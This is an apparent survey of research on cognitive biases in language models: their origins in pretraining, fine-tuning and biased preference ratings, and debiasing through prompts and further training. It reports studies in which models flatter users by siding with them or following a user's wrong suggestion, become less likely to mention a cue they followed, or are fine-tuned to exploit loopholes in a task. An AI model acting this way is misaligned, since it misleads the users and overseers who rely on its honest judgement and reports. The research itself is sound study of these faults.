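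Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random "flipped" prompt above a random "resisted" one, so 0.5 is chance. For a user's suggestion, the base models' probes scored 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, they averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. With the cue, the fine-tuned models' probes scored 0.83 for a user's suggestion and averaged 0.73 for the other five. The base models therefore held a clear trace of the response to a user's suggestion, but almost no trace of the responses to the other cues.

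Gupta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the signal three- to fivefold. This overstates the increase, because they subtracted the control from the base models' scores but only chance level from the fine-tuned models'. Their probes also looked for the fine-tuned model's pattern of mistakes, so they might have missed a latent bias that takes another form in the base model. Still, this is the most direct test so far, and it offers little support for a latent bias outside one kind of cue. No one has yet run a similar test on the certainty effect or belief bias.

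The fifth family was an exception, as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 5,580 pairs and the fine-tuned version on about 3,680. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the cause, though they could not test it. If they are right, a bias from fine-tuning can enter the next model's pretraining, which makes the two sources harder to tell apart.

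A newer Qwen model was also about equally biased before and after fine-tuning. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge research proposals, and finds that they are too optimistic. Of the proposals that experts had rated unsound, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B identified 19.0% as unsound, and the instruction-tuned version identified 19.2%. Fine-tuning evidently didn't cause this optimism. But if the base model was also trained on text written by chatbots, the result doesn't show that the optimism came from human writing.

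### Biases that appear in chatbots

The best evidence for fine-tuning as a source of bias comes from moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most models lean towards "no". The four models in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* also had a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose to help others 99.25% of the time when helping meant leaving things as they were, but only about half the time when it required action. People helped about half the time in both cases.

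To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Including Centaur makes the test better than a comparison of only the base model and the chatbot, because a base model may look unbiased when it simply can't answer properly. Centaur had learned to answer questions of this type and still lacked the biases. Fine-tuning in general is therefore not enough to create them, and they probably come from something in the chatbot's training.

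This result counts against a general claim that biases originate in pretraining. It doesn't contradict the cross-tuning results, because cross-tuning used only instruction data and included neither RLHF nor a yes–no test. The four models also can't just have copied how people answer, because their yes–no bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 in people. People might still prefer a chatbot that says no. The comparison covers one family of models and can't show whether the example answers or the preference ratings caused the bias.

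### Biased ratings

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several human biases that could affect preference ratings, including primacy, risk aversion and a tendency to agree, and notes that tired raters may favour longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the untested hypothesis that working conditions such as stress push many raters in the same direction. Averaging over more raters would not cancel a shared shift.

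Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, show that biased ratings could make a model more biased. They turned the questions in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark into pairs of answers, one biased and one not, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training on these ratings and about 1.8% of the time afterwards. After training on evenly split ratings instead, it gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time.

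The training turned the raters' 75% preference into a nearly universal one. This makes sense, because the reward model only has to score the biased answer higher, and the language model then learns to give whichever answer scores highest. A modest bias shared by most raters could therefore become a strong bias in a model. But Horter and colleagues invented the ratings, so their experiment shows that biased ratings can create a biased model, not that real ratings have done so.

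Even a bias in the reward model may come from pretraining rather than from the raters, because a reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models based on Llama and Gemma that favoured different values after training on the same preference data. The difference shrank with more data. As in cross-tuning, further training weakens the base model's influence but may not remove it.

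*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that all ten reward models in the study tended to score common English words higher than rare ones as answers to a question asking for the best thing. The paper compares this to people's preference for the familiar. The tendency could also be left over from pretraining, which teaches a model to expect common words.

### Changing the training text

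None of these experiments changes only the pretraining data. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) did this on a small scale in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained a model with 10 million parameters on a million equations of the kind needed to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data contained no sentences, and so no descriptions of human choices.

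The researchers made several versions of the training data. In one, all probabilities from 0 to 1 and all amounts up to 300 were equally common. In another, the numbers followed everyday patterns. Probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than those near the middle, as in the phrases English speakers use for chance, and small sums were much more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts.

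The model trained on realistic numbers represented them in a way that resembles prospect theory. The researchers reduced its internal representation of each number to a single value and fitted the theory's curves to the results. The probability curve had a γ of 0.58, close to the human estimate of 0.61 for gains. Loss aversion was 1.4, above the neutral value of 1 but well below the human estimate of 2.25. The versions trained on evenly spread numbers had fewer of these human-like distortions. Since the architecture was the same, the difference must come from the training data or from chance variation between runs.

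A statistical formula based on the model's representations also explained 70.8% of the variation in a large set of human choices between gambles, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory and 21.0% for the same network without training. This is limited evidence about the source of bias, because the model never chose a gamble itself and the researchers fitted the formula to the human choices it was meant to explain. Training the network on evenly spread numbers also gave almost the same result, at 69.3%.

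The study shows that human-like distortions of value and probability can arise without human opinions to copy. People and models may both adapt to a world in which small sums are common and large ones rare. This would differ from inheriting a bias from human text, although it could produce similar biases. Whether it explains any bias in a large language model is unknown, because such models are trained on both these numbers and a great deal of text by people who are loss-averse or who write about loss aversion.

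Training text includes psychology papers, which describe biases in order to warn against them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B one of three papers on loss aversion, then asked them to accept or reject gambles. The papers estimated human loss aversion at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even though the papers called it a bias.

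Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if models copy the biases it describes. However, their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that imitated the people in the paper may have been following instructions. Another of their experiments, which had no such instruction, described two currencies of equal value and said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency, because 12 is more than 11, yet both models tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. The result shows how readily models copy behaviour described in a prompt, but a model might respond differently to the same description when it is one of billions of sentences in pretraining.

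To test directly whether models inherit a bias from their pretraining text, researchers could pretrain the same network on two collections of text that differ only in how much human bias they contain, fine-tune both versions in the same way, and repeat everything with several seeds. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different texts but decided it was too expensive. It would be cheap with a network the size of the arithmetic model, but a network that small might not understand the questions in a bias test.

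## Reducing a bias by changing the prompt

Changing the prompt doesn't require access to a model's weights, so any user can try to reduce a bias this way, whatever its source. The usual methods are to warn the model about the bias, show it examples, have it rewrite the question, or ask it for several estimates.

Echterhoff and colleagues tried the first three on their admissions test. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of students admitted when the question was about admitting them, followed by the percentage admitted when it was about rejecting them.

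| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 / 52.0 | 37.5 / 78.0 | 0.2 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| With a warning | 55.5 / 52.0 | 36.0 / 83.0 | 15.3 / 14.3 | 2.0 / 7.8 |
| With an example of one student | 44.5 / 35.0 | 42.5 / 83.5 | 43.2 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 100.0 |
| With examples of two students | 41.0 / 38.0 | 37.0 / 94.0 | 72.9 / 99.9 | 54.2 / 0.0 |
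| Rewritten by the model | 43.5 / 51.5 | 27.0 / 28.0 | 35.5 / 31.1 | 46.2 / 39.5 |

### Warnings

The warning was a single sentence, "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias." It is easy to add and doesn't require the user to know which bias to expect. Echterhoff and colleagues report small improvements overall, but the results were uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo's framing gap shrank from 16.5 to 3.5 percentage points, while GPT-4's grew from 40.5 to 47.0, a change that could be due to chance. In the gender test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided in favor of both women and men far more often with the warning, but the increase was larger for women, so the gap between them rose from 8.5 to 15.5 points.

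A warning can also name the bias. Sumita and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare pairs of texts after telling them that 80% of people preferred one of the two. They ran each comparison twice, changing which text the majority supposedly preferred. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 followed the majority both times in 52.4% of pairs. A warning about this "bandwagon effect" reduced that to 26.0%, and reduced GPT-4's figure from 21.4% to 14.2%. A warning about order bias had almost no effect. GPT-4 chose by position in 15.2% of pairs without the warning and 15.3% with it. This may be because a model can disregard a sentence about the majority but has to read the texts in some order.

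Even when a warning lowers a bias score, it can make individual decisions worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studies social bias, but its method would work for any irrelevant fact. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far this information moved the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of "yes".

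Including race and gender in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 47. An instruction to ignore race and gender increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. Both instructions reduced the average differences between groups, which is what a bias score usually measures, but they moved individual answers further from those GPT-4.1 gave without this information.

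A warning can also reverse a bias. Christian and Mazor described disputes between the user and another person to GPT-4.1, and found that it tended to side with the user. Its log-odds of supporting a position were 9.34 higher when the position was the user's than when it was the other person's. When the model was instructed not to favour the user, its log-odds were 5.94 lower for the user's position than for the other person's.

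### Worked examples

Examples take more work than warnings, because someone has to write them for each bias and setting. They also make every prompt longer. For the framing test, Echterhoff and colleagues showed the same student under both questions and stated that the outcome should be the same, without saying what it should be.

The examples narrowed GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap but not GPT-4's. With two students, GPT-4's gap grew to 57 points, an increase too large to be explained by chance. Llama-2-7B went from rejecting nearly everyone to admitting nearly everyone after one example. With two students, it admitted about half when asked one question and nobody when asked the other.

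One reason for such failures may be that the model copies the example's answer instead of applying the principle that equal profiles deserve equal ratings. In the gender test, the example showed a woman and a man with the same profile, both rated good at maths, and Llama-2-7B then gave every student that rating. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the same example reduced the share of students GPT-4 rated good at maths from about 35% to 13% for both sexes. Echterhoff and colleagues add that examples of a bias need a lot of explanation, and the extra text can distract a model from its instructions.

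In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) also found that adding examples to a step-by-step procedure for reducing social bias did not consistently help. A single example lowered two of three models' accuracy on a reasoning test. Having the model answer first and then revise its answer using the same procedure worked better.

### Having the model rewrite the question

In the method that Echterhoff and colleagues call selfhelp, the model first rewrites the prompt so that a reviewer "would not be biased by cognitive bias", then answers the new version. This takes one extra model call per question, but nobody has to identify the bias or write examples.

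Selfhelp cut GPT-4's framing gap to 1 point because, as described earlier, GPT-4 rewrote both questions in neutral wording and so answered nearly the same question twice. This shows that GPT-4 can find and remove slanted wording, but not how it would respond if the wording were still there.

The method therefore fails when the model's rewritten prompt still contains whatever triggers the bias. GPT-4 left slanted wording in only 2.7% of its rewritten framing prompts, and it removed the student's gender every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo removed gender from only about 9% of prompts, and its gender gap was still 15 points after rewriting.

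Rewriting the prompt also spread the models' choices more evenly among the four lab applicants, which is harder to explain. In the example that Echterhoff and colleagues print, the applicants stay in their original order, so the trigger for primacy bias is still present. But the new prompt tells the model to evaluate each candidate's qualifications and fit, which may have encouraged a closer comparison.

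Rewriting a prompt removes the trigger only if the model answers the new version in a new conversation. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 the original question and a version without race and gender in the same conversation, and told it to consider only the redacted version. Its answers still differed by 7.25 on the log-odds scale from those it gave when it had never seen the race and gender, almost twice the difference with no intervention. When a fresh copy of the model receives only the redacted question, the removed facts can't affect its answer. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), which adapts selfhelp to social bias, accordingly uses a new session for the rewritten prompt.

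Echterhoff and colleagues couldn't use rewriting in their anchoring test, because the trigger is the model's own earlier decisions. Instead, they showed each model all the students and its decisions, and asked it to change any decisions that might be biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 5.2% of its decisions, GPT-4 17.5%, Llama-2-7B 39.9% and Llama-2-13B 52.1%. A model that decided every case again by tossing a coin would change about 50%, so the Llama models' revisions look more like inconsistency than correction. A low rate isn't proof of success, because the model may have changed the wrong decisions.

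### Prompts that contain several biases

If a prompt contains several bias triggers, a single rewrite may miss some of them. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, propose self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. The model splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each is biased. If it finds any bias, it identifies the type, rewrites the prompt and starts again, until it finds none. Each full round takes three calls to the model, not counting the final answer.

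They tested four models on financial, medical and legal questions with known answers, adding up to three sentences that favoured the wrong option. One stated that this option was correct for 70% of questions, another that most people chose it, and a third that choosing the other option by mistake would be severely punished. When the financial questions included all three sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 1.6% right. Selfhelp raised this to 45.6%, and the self-adaptive method raised it to 84.8%. For GPT-4o, the two methods raised the score from 19% to 88% and 96%, respectively.

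The next table averages their results over all 12 combinations of model and subject, including prompts with only one added sentence.

| Method | Average change in accuracy (points) | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | +8.0 | 11 of 12 |
| Examples | −3.5 | 7 of 12 |
| Selfhelp | +24.1 | 9 of 12 |
| Self-adaptive debiasing | +36.6 | 12 of 12 |

Lyu and colleagues write that examples did worse than no treatment in all settings, but their averages show this in only five of the 12 combinations. GPT-4o did especially badly on the financial questions, where examples lowered its average accuracy from 61.5% to 24.5%.

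Repetition matters mainly when there are several triggers. Using only one round, with no check for bias, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on financial questions with all three trigger sentences from 84.8% to 64.8%. With one trigger sentence, its accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

These figures overstate how useful the method would be in practice, because the added sentences always pointed to the wrong answer. In a real prompt, such sentences can carry information. If 70% of similar questions really do have answer B, that is a base rate, and the model should use it under Bayes' rule. If only a wrong choice of A is punished, choosing B is reasonable when the answer is uncertain. Deleting these sentences as "biased" would then make decisions worse.

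### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several and averaging them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether this works for language models. The prompt asks for five estimates in a single answer, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and a program calculates the weighted average. This makes the answer longer but needs no extra calls to the model.

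The November 2026 study covered six model configurations. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some comparing the two formats and others measuring the biases themselves. Eleven showed an effect in a definite direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest size Jhang had defined as important, and it was harmful. In that test, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, which should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 10.7 percentage points, but reduced the average error of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points.

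The results for anchoring were just as mixed. Jhang told the models that the anchors came from a random number generator, and measured their pull on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. With five estimates, the pull on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but the pull on gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

A follow-up with four models separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Some problems required Bayes' rule, while others gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall chance of success.

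| Requested answer | Average error on Bayes problems (points) | Gap between success and failure wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Worked arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking for five estimates without weights nearly eliminated the framing gap but increased the error on Bayes problems. Asking for weights as well increased both the gap and the error. A plain average of the same five numbers gave almost the same error as the weighted average, so the request for weights must have changed the numbers that the models produced.

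Worked arithmetic did best on both measures, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps with framing when a model can calculate the answer. But the instructions have to suit the problem. In an exploratory test, Jhang had models write a starting probability, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate. Those steps suit Bayes' rule, but the framing problems need a weighted average, and GPT-4o-mini's gap on them rose from 13.1 to 32.6 points.

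### Considering the opposite framing

A prompt can leave the original frame in place and make the model consider the opposite frame too. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses this method to try to reduce social bias. The model answers the question, restates the question with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. This takes four model calls per question.

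Lim and colleagues' main test uses BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. Each question describes two people and asks which one fits a positive or negative description. They used only questions that give too little information to decide, so the right answer is always "unknown". Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the average bias by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92%. Other debiasing prompts also lowered the average bias, but often reduced that difference less.

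A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on both measures (the constant-answer fault), so the reductions alone don't show that the models weigh evidence more fairly. Lim and colleagues also tested yes/no decisions about people, but there they measured whether the gap between demographic groups changed with the framing. They did not measure whether the same applicant gets the same decision under both framings, as BiasBuster does, so DeFrame remains untested against that kind of framing bias.

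### Which method suits which bias

The choice depends mainly on whether the user can remove the trigger without losing useful information.

- For slanted wording or a fact that should not matter, the best method is a neutral rewrite in a new conversation. Someone should check that the trigger is gone and that nothing relevant went with it.
- For the influence of earlier decisions, the equivalent is to judge each case in a separate conversation. This suits admissions unless there is a quota, in which case earlier decisions do matter.
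- For the order of options, which nobody can remove, asking in both orders and averaging the answers is more reliable than a warning.
- For problems with a calculable answer, the prompt should ask for the calculation.
- For pressure from a majority opinion, a warning that names the bias is worth trying.

Anchoring is hard to reduce when the anchoring number has to stay in the prompt. Huang, Bie and colleagues found that none of the strategies they tried eliminated it, and Kraishan found only a small and uncertain reduction from restating every number.

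Prompts that tell a model to correct itself are the most likely to make things worse, because the model may correct too much or in the wrong place. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also report that debiasing prompts backfired on judgement tasks in CogBias. Sumita and colleagues' other method, asking for the answer most people would give, raised GPT-3.5's rate of following the majority from 52.4% to 95.5%. This increase is to be expected, because the prompt already included the majority's opinion.

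## Reducing a bias by further training

Further training changes a model's weights, so nobody has to spot the bias in each new prompt. But the result is harder to judge. A fine-tuned model may do well on new questions that resemble its training questions, yet still show the same bias in another format. Other biases may remain as strong as before, and the model may lose some of its general ability.

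### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. Most later work builds on a version that Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
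2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark by the user that the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

The model learns from its own responses, so nobody needs to know the right answers. The cue points to a random option, which is sometimes the right one.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 of these pairs. They also included 10,000 ordinary requests with the model's own answers so that it would keep following instructions. The only cue in training was a user's suggestion, which they worded in many ways. They gave a control model the same amount of further training without any cues.

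They then tested nine cues on questions from datasets they had not used in training. The score is how often the model picks a particular wrong answer when the cue points to it, minus how often it picks that answer without the cue. The "Are you sure?" row of the table instead shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer, and the last row shows how often it changed its choice when two options swapped places.

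| Cue | Before (%) | Control (%) | Consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
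| Result of a bet, when the question is whether it was worth making | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

After consistency training, the effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average for the eight held-out cues fell by 37%, from 43% to 27%. Some of the held-out drop came from further training of any kind, since the control model's average fell by 12%. Compared with the control, consistency training reduced the held-out average by about 28%. When Chua and colleagues used only one wording of the suggestion in training, the held-out average fell by 20% instead of 37%.

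This test is demanding because neither the questions nor the biases appeared in training. Most of the cues are not classic cognitive biases, but some are closely related. Sticking to a planted answer resembles anchoring, and judging a bet by its result is a well-known human error.

The method failed to reduce the bias from the order of options. Chua and colleagues point out that the method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, and a list of options always has some order. Loss aversion raises a similar problem, because the possible loss can't be removed without changing the gamble. Anchoring is easier, since the prompt can leave out the number. For framing, a neutral question could serve as the unbiased version.

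Training on suggestions didn't make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. Chua and colleagues gave it ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy (0 bits means identical answers, and 1 bit is as varied as a coin toss). Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as in the control. Paraphrases are closer to framing than any of the nine cues are, so reducing a framing effect would probably require separate training pairs.

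General ability changed little. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's accuracy fell slightly further. The score on a test of following instructions went from 8.35 to 8.41 out of 10.

### Matching activations, answers or rates

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method with three alternatives in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Their own method, activation consistency training, penalises the squared difference between the model's activations on the prompt with the cue and on the prompt without it, over the text that both prompts share at the end. It doesn't train the model on answers.

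Another alternative was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each pair contained the model's answer without the cue, which was preferred, and its answer with the cue, which was rejected. The last alternative was ordinary fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The table gives the results for the smallest and the most capable of their five models. "Resisted" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer.

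| Training | Gemma 2 2B: resisted | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resisted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Consistency training | 61.7 | 61.6 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Activation consistency | 64.0 | 58.6 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 72.0 | 60.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Old answers | 61.8 | 52.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 |

Preference optimisation worked best on the small model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic. One possible reason is that Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many of the "rejected" answers may have been good ones. Training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered Gemini's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 24 points, which is a strong reason to train a model on its own answers instead. The sycophancy test used new questions but the same kind of cue as in training, so it doesn't measure the effect on biases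 that were not in the training data.

Consistency training copies a whole response, although only the final choice needs to stay the same. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, use reinforcement learning to match only how often the model follows the cue. Let p be the share of sampled responses that choose the suggested answer when the cue is present, and q the share that choose it without the cue. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

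−(p − q)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model chooses that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to resist an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested that cue and five unseen ones on much harder questions. On the trained cue, ordinary consistency training worked better than rate matching. On the unseen cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT-OSS-20B. Ordinary consistency training had made that model more likely to stick to a planted earlier answer, which cancelled out its gains elsewhere. (It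 also made both models less likely to mention a cue they had followed, which matters for whether the bias has really gone.)

Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary consistency training, but it needed 128 sampled responses to each version of every question. Accuracy on questions without cues didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence about general ability, because the questions were so hard that the models got only 11% to 13% of them right before this training.

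In principle, rate matching also does not need a clean prompt, because the target can be the average rate over several versions of a question, such as every order of the options. That would extend the method to primacy bias, but all the experiments took the target from a clean prompt.

The position of the cue also matters. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods, including the three described above. The training cues always came before the answer options. When the same kind of cue came after the options, most of the trained models were much less resistant to it. Llama 3.1 8B trained with rate matching was the least affected by the cue's position.

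### When the clean answer is biased

Consistency training assumes that the model answers well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, by fine-tuning open-weight models to misbehave in various ways and then applying consistency training. In the models they had made sycophantic, activation consistency training raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. Ordinary consistency training raised it by an average of 10.0 points and lowered it in 7 of 20 runs, so that increase could be due to chance.

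Africa and Mani say their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their own sycophantic models often showed the unwanted behaviour even on clean prompts, so the training spread it. The same methods sharply reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in a task, so consistency training doesn't always entrench bad behaviour.

For cognitive biases, this means the choice of clean prompt determines what the model learns. In BiasBuster's framing test, for example, using the "admit" question as the clean version would push both of GPT-4's admission rates towards 37.5%, while using the "reject" question would push them towards 78.0%. Either choice would close the framing gap without making the decisions better.

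### Discounting biased ratings

Horter and colleagues, whose simulated ratings made Mistral-7B much more biased, also tried to reduce the bias by giving less weight during RLHF to ratings that look biased.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

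Here β measures how reliably raters prefer the better answer. If answer 1 scores 2 points higher than answer 2, the probability that a rater prefers it is 88% when β is 1, but 51% when β is 0.02. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual ratings as probable as possible. When β is close to zero, a rating is about equally probable whatever the scores are, so the rating hardly affects the scores.

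Developers usually give every rating the same β. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it for each rating:

β = logistic(k(t − D))

D is the estimated chance that the rating reflects a cognitive bias, t is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how steeply β falls there. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, a rating with D = 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. If the two answers start with equal scores, the second rating moves them about 55 times as much as the first. An unbiased rating needs to count only a little more than three times as much as a biased one to outweigh three of them, so this difference is more than enough.

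Another language model estimates D by judging which of the two answers is more biased. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so a rater who chooses the less biased answer to a tricky question keeps full weight.

On test items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. Horter and colleagues emphasise the comparison with Mistral-7B without any fine-tuning, which gave it 42.4% of the time. They also trained models on the same biased ratings with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random, and these models all gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time. The method therefore prevented the damage that the biased ratings did to the other models.

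It is less clear how much the model learned from the ratings. When the simulated ratings were split evenly between the biased and unbiased answers, they gave no overall reason to prefer the unbiased one. A fixed β of 1 produced 47.9% unbiased answers in that case, while the new method produced 82.7%. The extra information must have come from the judge. None of the fixed or random baselines uses the judge, so comparing the method with them can't show whether the formula works better than training directly on the judge's choices.

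Horter and colleagues also had to correct the judge, a small Mistral model. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which it was usually wrong, then reversed its verdicts on those. The method therefore requires knowing in advance which biases to expect. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point, and the model probably ended up more biased than before training.

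The training and test items came from the same benchmark and covered the same 29 biases, so the main result applies only to unseen items. In a smaller experiment that tested an unseen format, Horter and colleagues trained a model on a separate set of 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, then tested it on 100 anchoring items from the benchmark. It gave the unbiased answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. Neither experiment tested a model on biases that were absent from its training.

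The further training did not appear to reduce general ability. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points. TruthfulQA was the only general test, and it doesn't measure reasoning.

### Training against particular biases

Few studies train a model specifically against anchoring, and the results are weak. Huang, Bie and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on their own unbiased conversations. The share of questions with an anchoring effect fell from 34.7% to 33.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 37.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, a change of two or three questions in about 100. All the improvement came from questions that mentioned an irrelevant number, and none from those that began with a higher-or-lower question. The test used unseen items in the same format and measured only anchoring, not general ability.

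Training has worked better on overreaction, the tendency to read too much into recent news when making a forecast. One test compares each change in a forecast with the error that follows. The change doesn't predict the error when forecasters respond correctly to news, but when they overreact, forecasts that have just gone up tend to be too high. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on the forecasts a rational forecaster would have made corrected its overreaction. Telling the model to act as a rational investor did not correct it, and warning the model against extrapolating reduced it only partly.

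This study had an advantage over the work on anchoring because the norm gives a target for every question. The model could learn how far to move its forecast, whereas consistency training only teaches a model to disregard something. But the model learned this on financial forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether it would also respond correctly to evidence about, say, a medical diagnosis.

For framing, *Framing Matters* (2026) argues for changing a model's activations instead. Its benchmark keeps the facts of a decision the same but varies the values that the surrounding story appeals to. Its method, VALIGN, uses a projection to remove the part of the activations associated with the framing. This reduced the number of decisions that changed with the framing, for every type of framing and model architecture tested.

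Training can also teach a procedure for avoiding bias. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 examples of the step-by-step method for reducing social bias described in the previous section. This preserved accuracy on reasoning tests but reduced bias only modestly and unevenly. Having the model revise its answer during use reduced bias more, whether or not it had been fine-tuned. Their tests included kinds of social bias absent from the training examples, but did not include biases in decisions.

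### Overcorrection

Training a model to resist a cue can overcorrect. The model may ignore a number that it should use, or it may shift its answers away from every number, which reverses the original bias. An ordinary bias test won't reveal the first fault, because its cues never contain useful information.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a model should give a cue. Suppose a question has four options and a user suggests B. If users are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly, they suggest B 70% of the time when B is right and 10% of the time when another option is right. So the model should multiply the odds of B against any other option by seven. It should ignore the suggestion if users choose at random, and rule B out if they are always wrong.

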